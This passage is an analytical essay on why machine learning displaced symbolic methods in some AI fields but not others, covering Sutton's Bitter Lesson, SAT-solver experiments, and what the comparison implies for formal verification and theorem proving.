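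Omohundro replied, in essence, that engineers do not have to model the whole world because they can choose designs simple enough to analyse and leave a safety margin for whatever they cannot measure. The 2023 manifesto applies the same idea to computer chips, which would run an AI system only with proof of permission and erase their secrets if someone tampered with them. Omohundro also expected AI to make both the modelling and the proofs much easier.

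This answer is reasonable for a lock or a chip, where the designer controls most of what matters. It works less well for an AI system that gives medical advice or persuades voters, because the harm depends on how people respond, which no one has a formal model of. Progress since 2024 has been uneven, as Dickson's argument would suggest. Proofs about code have become far easier to produce, but deciding what to prove and what to assume about the world still depends on human experts.

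The Signal proof has this limit even though it concerns software alone. It assumes that the low-level cryptographic functions work correctly, and it covers the encryption library but not the rest of the app. As Tom's Hardware points out, it probably would not catch a malicious version of the app with extra code to copy the user's messages.

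## Why some fields changed and others did not

Learned methods took over image recognition about a year after their first clear win, while SAT solvers still search much as they did in the late 1990s. In the table, "general lead" means the date when learned methods took the lead in the field as a whole.

| Field | What learning replaced | First clear win | General lead | Years between | Symbolic parts still in use |
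|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Hand-designed features and statistical classifiers | 2012 | 2013 | 1 | None in the network |
| Translation, first change | Hand-written grammars and dictionaries | No date | Mid-2000s at Google | About 15 from the first proposal | None of the rules |
| Translation, second change | Statistical phrase-based systems | 2014 or 2015 | 2016 | 1 to 2 | A short search over words |
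| Chess | Hand-written evaluation | 2017 | 2020 | Just under 3 | Alpha-beta search |
| SAT solving | Some of the programmers' work | 2025, if code edited by AI counts | Open until August 2028 | – | Clause learning, proof checkers |
| First-order proving | Choice of clauses, in some versions | None | None | – | Saturation |
| Proof assistants | People's work on proofs | 2024 | 2025, on tests | 1 | Tactics, kernel |
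| Classical planning | Hand-written heuristics, in some planners | 2026, if LeanPlan counts | Open until October 2029 | – | Search, proof checkers |
| Programs from descriptions | People's work on code | 2021, without a symbolic rival | Does not apply | – | Compilers, test suites |
| Programs from specifications | Little | None | None | – | Search, SMT solvers |
| Automatic verifiers | Little | None | None | – | SAT and SMT solvers |
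| Verification hints and proofs | People's work | No common test | Not established | – | SMT solvers, proof checkers |

Four rows meet the three-year standard for an abrupt change. Chess is the only one in which learning replaced part of a leading symbolic program, and the program kept its search.

### More computation

The best-known explanation for such changes is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher. He argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes these programs. He thinks researchers keep making this mistake because they plan for the computers they have, while computation keeps getting cheaper.

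In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton names search and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computation. People often cite the essay as an argument for learning over symbolic AI, but his first example is Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov mainly by searching. The researchers who lost out had tried to program a human understanding of chess, and they objected that brute force was not how people played.

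On this reading, Sutton's lesson fits the table well. Most of the surviving symbolic parts search or check, while the parts that disappeared contained people's judgments about what matters in a picture or a chess position. Chess fits the lesson twice, because programs that relied on search first beat those that relied on human knowledge, and learning later replaced the hand-written evaluation of positions.

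SAT solving fits this pattern less well. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one, allowing each solver 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

| Solvers | Solved on a 1999 computer | Solved on a 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three from 1996 to 2003 | 37 to 73 | 71 to 93 |
| Three from 2016 to 2019 | 77 to 106 | 188 to 195 |

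The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one. So two decades of human ideas about search improved performance at least as much as two decades of faster hardware. The comparison may be slightly biased toward the new solvers, because researchers had often tuned their programs on these formulas. Still, human ideas kept improving the solvers, whereas Sutton's lesson might lead us to expect that progress to stall. Sutton could answer that clause learning is a general method, with no built-in knowledge of circuits or timetables, but then we can no longer use his lesson to predict whether machine learning will replace it.

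The specialist SAT solvers that AI agents wrote in 2026 are a clearer exception, because they win by using narrow knowledge, an approach Sutton expects to lose in the long run. Green and colleagues found that about 61% of the solvers built solutions or proofs directly from the structure of the problem, and 97% included a check to reject formulas without the expected structure.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that learning moves human work elsewhere instead of removing it. The designers of convolutional networks built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, because learning it from examples would take far more computation. They did not build in other knowledge, and one network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid this mistake because they know that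 stop signs are red. More labelled pictures could fix it, but Brooks considers labelling another way of building knowledge in. He wants any comparison of methods to count all the resources used, including people's work on networks and training data.

Brooks's point fits ImageNet, where people sorted millions of pictures by hand, and proof assistants, where models learned from libraries that people had written. It fits AlphaZero less well, because people designed its network and search but it needed no human games. The older programs were still displaced. The people who designed SIFT features lost their place in the field, even if others then had to work just as hard on networks.

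### The cost of building by hand

A related explanation is based on the relative cost of human labour and computing. The natural world has endless rare complications, so each improvement to a vision or language system takes more work than the last. People or computers can do that work. When computers were expensive, it made sense for people to write the rules, but as computing became cheaper, automatic optimisation improved systems faster than people could by hand.

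Expert systems fit this account because their rules needed so many people to maintain them, but SAT solving does not, as the time leap experiment shows. A likely reason is that the rules for combining clauses are few and complete, so a programmer who gets them right never has to add another for an unusual formula. Hand-built programs can therefore remain competitive much longer in logic than in vision.

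People who give this account often define GOFAI more broadly, as any system built mainly by human effort, which would include hand-designed image features such as SIFT. The claim about 2014 would then be true of image recognition, but that is no reason to expect a method that beat SIFT to also beat a theorem prover.

This account is based on the assumption that only people can write rules, but AI agents built on language models can now write specialist SAT solvers with little effort. Green and colleagues used simulations to find when this would be worthwhile, counting the time needed to write the solver. With more than 2,000 formulas to solve, writing a specialist solver was the best choice for most families of formulas, whatever the size of the computer. AI agents could therefore increase the number of symbolic programs in use, even as fewer people write them.

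### Training by gradient

Tegmark and Omohundro attribute the success of neural networks to their being differentiable. For every adjustable number in a network, calculus shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. Training can then improve all the numbers together, a little at a time. A Python program can't be improved this way, because changing one character may break it completely. Finding a better program requires searching an exponentially large set of separate candidates.

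AlexNet fits this explanation because it had 60 million numbers to adjust, but the explanation cannot account for when the change happened. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based on interviews and publication data, points out that AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of a 1989 network with about 10,000 adjustable numbers. Both networks were differentiable, but AlexNet had graphics cards to train it and a much larger set of pictures.

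Program synthesis shows another limit. *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016) compared gradient training with symbolic solvers on the same 12 small programming tasks. Gradient training adjusts a program in small steps, so *TerpreT* replaced the program's definite choices with mixtures, such as 70% "move left" and 30% "move right". Training then adjusted the mixtures until, ideally, each settled on a single choice.

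Sketch, a symbolic synthesizer, solved all 12 tasks within the four-hour limit. Gradient training succeeded at least once on only six, even with the best settings the researchers found. On one task, finding a program that subtracts 1 from a binary number, an SMT solver took 1.6 seconds. Gradient training took 163 seconds per run and succeeded in one run out of 20 with its ordinary settings.

Gradient training often got stuck. In a simplified version of one test, a program has to find a row of zeros and ones in which all neighbours are equal. Suppose it reaches 0000 1111. There is only one mismatch, but changing either digit beside it just moves the mismatch along. The program would have to change four digits at once, because no smaller change reduces the number of mismatches. In the full test, ordinary gradient training always succeeded with 4 digits, 14% of the time with 16, and never with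 32.

Gaunt and colleagues limited their conclusion to direct search over programs and expected learning to help guide such a search. Language models later succeeded in a similar way. Gradient training adjusts the model that writes the program, but the program is still a string of separate symbols that someone has to test or prove correct. The same is true of a model that writes proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro also infer that networks lose their advantage after training, because ordinary code could run the algorithm they have found. Chess does not support this inference. Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written formula and kept the network, and nobody appears to have turned the network into readable rules of equal strength. Language models that write heuristics for planners are closer to what Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind, but these models write new code instead of translating their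 own inner workings.

### Shared tests

Koch and Peterson put more weight on how researchers compare methods. Until the mid-1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA gave leading AI researchers large grants with little outside evaluation. Then a programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a competition. Teams would run their programs on speech recordings they had not seen, and the team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would get the grant. All teams had to share their methods.

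In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat the only other entrant, a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively, which settled an argument that had gone on for decades. The statistical method, called a hidden Markov model, dated from the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering", and earlier computers had been too weak to train it well.

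Speech recognition is therefore a better precedent for the strong reading of the claim about 2014 than most of the fields in the table, because the methods that were replaced were symbolic. But the replacement happened about 25 years before 2014, and Sutton describes the resulting change across language processing as gradual, taking decades.

ImageNet fits the explanation well, since nearly every team could see the result in 2012 and switch. Koch and Peterson estimate that publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013 while work on other kinds of machine learning stayed roughly level. SAT solving does not fit, because it has had regular contests since 2002, with common formulas and strict rules, and every known winner still relies on clause learning. A shared test helps researchers recognise a better method quickly, but only after someone has invented one.

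Tests can even make a field more conservative. When researchers are judged by their scores, the safest plan is to make small improvements to the current winner. Koch and Peterson use this to explain why deep learning crowded out other approaches after 2012. The same habit may protect clause learning, since most contest entrants start from a strong existing solver. The University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026) records an award to Armin Biere for open-source solvers that many winners built on. The solver that language models edited for the 2025 contest was a version of his Kissat.

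### Data and guarantees

The cases suggest two further conditions. The first is plenty of training data. Image recognition and translation each had more than a million examples, while the public database used by Green and colleagues holds only 31,809 SAT formulas, and some of its families contain just two formulas.

One of those families shows how much the examples matter. It contained a single formula, with its variables renamed and its clauses reordered, which by chance was in the test set. The agent had never seen one like it, and its specialist solver scored about 10,000 times worse than the established solvers. With that formula excluded, it did better than they did.

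Chess does not fit this condition as stated, because AlphaZero started with no games. It could generate its own, so the condition should perhaps be plentiful data or an easy way to produce it. SAT solving is an exception even to this broader condition. A program can generate and label any number of random formulas, as was done for NeuroSAT, but training on random formulas has not produced a network that can compete on problems involving circuits and timetables.

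The other condition is whether an answer has to be guaranteed or only usually right. A translation with one awkward word is still useful, but a circuit that fails on one input may be worthless. SAT solving needs guarantees because its users have to trust every answer. According to SAT Competition's *Output Format*, even the programs that check the solvers' proofs are formally verified. Checking proofs may make a solver slower. Besides its winning parallel solver, SAtRes entered a version that checked proofs as it ran. That version did much worse, although it also used a different solver inside.

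Proof assistants also require every answer to be guaranteed, yet learned provers advanced quickly there. Chess requires no such guarantee, since a program can play well without proving that its move is best, yet the leading program still relies on symbolic search. The need for a guarantee therefore does not rule out learning, but it does keep a symbolic part in the system, either in the search or in the checker.

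None of these explanations accounts for every row. A simpler pattern in the table is that learning advanced fastest where no strong symbolic program already did the same job. It competed with statistical systems in images and translation, and with people in proof-assistant work and everyday programming. Where symbolic search was already fast and reliable, learned methods mostly guided it or helped to write it. Chess is an intermediate case, because its search was excellent but its evaluation could still improve a lot. This pattern comes from the same cases it describes, so it needs testing on others.

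### The analogy as an argument

Tegmark and Omohundro compress their analogy into one sentence. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Around 2014, symbolic methods dominated several fields of AI.
2. Machine learning transformed those fields soon afterwards.
3. In 2023, theorem proving resembled those fields in the ways that made them change.
4. Therefore, machine learning would probably soon transform theorem proving.

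Each of the first two premises is true of some fields, but both are rarely true of the same field. Symbolic programs led SAT solving, planning and synthesis from specifications in 2014, and none of these fields had a revolution in the next few years. Image recognition and translation changed from one kind of machine learning to another. Chess comes closest to satisfying both premises, since a machine learning program first beat a leading symbolic one in 2017, but only one component changed.

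The analogy also has a selection problem. Tegmark and Omohundro describe their fields as ripe for transformation, but one can say that with confidence only about fields that later changed, so any collection of such fields will show change. A fairer test starts with every field that symbolic programs led in 2014, which in the table are chess, SAT solving, first-order proving, planning, synthesis from specifications and automatic verification. By late 2026, learned methods had clearly taken over a central component in only one of the six, chess.

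One in six is a rough figure. Several of these fields use the same solvers, so they are not independent cases, and two of them may be changing now. They are also not a random sample of AI, since most are closely related to theorem proving, but that makes them more relevant to a forecast about it. Sutton's examples are not a random sample either, since he chose chess, Go, speech and vision for their prominence and does not discuss SAT solving or planning.

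Theorem proving differs from image recognition and translation because a computer can check a proof quickly and exactly. Image labels can be wrong, and BLEU scores are only a rough guide to translation quality. A sound kernel accepts no invalid proof of the statement it receives, so a model can practise on vast numbers of problems without anyone marking its work. However, checking is fast only relative to the length of the proof, and for some formulas clause learning can produce only exponentially long proofs.

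Formal verification has an exact checker, which helps learning and is a reason to expect faster progress than in fields where people have to label the examples. The checker is also a symbolic part worth keeping, since no learned method needs to replace it. Machine learning is therefore more likely to transform the field, but less likely to replace its symbolic methods completely. An exact checker is not enough by itself to cause a transformation, because SAT solving has had exact checkers for years and clause learning, a symbolic method, still leads.

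The forecast for proof assistants nevertheless came true, and the same passage contains better arguments for it, which do not depend on what happened in other fields around 2014. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed out that proofs are easy to check. They also expected that automatic translation into formal languages would soon produce "massive training datasets", which is close to what AlphaProof's developers did a year later.

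### The closest case for each part of verification

Formal verification combines several tasks, and different rows of the table are relevant to each. These comparisons are analogies, so direct results on verification should count for more where they exist.

The closest precedent for proof scripts, invariants and lemmas is proof assistants, where machine learning also took over work that people had been doing. That change was fast, and recent projects on CompCert and Signal suggest that a similar one has begun in formal verification.

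SAT and SMT solvers handle the logical conditions behind those proofs, so the closest precedent here is SAT solving. It suggests that symbolic search will remain, with language models writing or tuning more of the code. The same applies to model checkers that verify chips without human help.

Writing a program for formal verification resembles everyday coding, where machine learning models now write much of the code. Verified code must also be proved to meet a formal specification, but a model can use failed proofs to correct its mistakes.

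Writing the specification is more like translation. Someone must turn an intention expressed in ordinary language into a formal statement. Language models can draft such statements, but no program can check a draft against what the person meant. If translation is a guide, learned methods could become good at this quickly and still make occasional errors that only a careful reader would notice.

No field in the table replaced an exact checker with a learned method, so there is no precedent there for replacing the proof checker. A network that was right 99.9% of the time would be a worse proof checker than a short program that applies the rules exactly. Learned methods may well write new checkers, as they now write solvers, but people would have to read or verify that code before trusting it.
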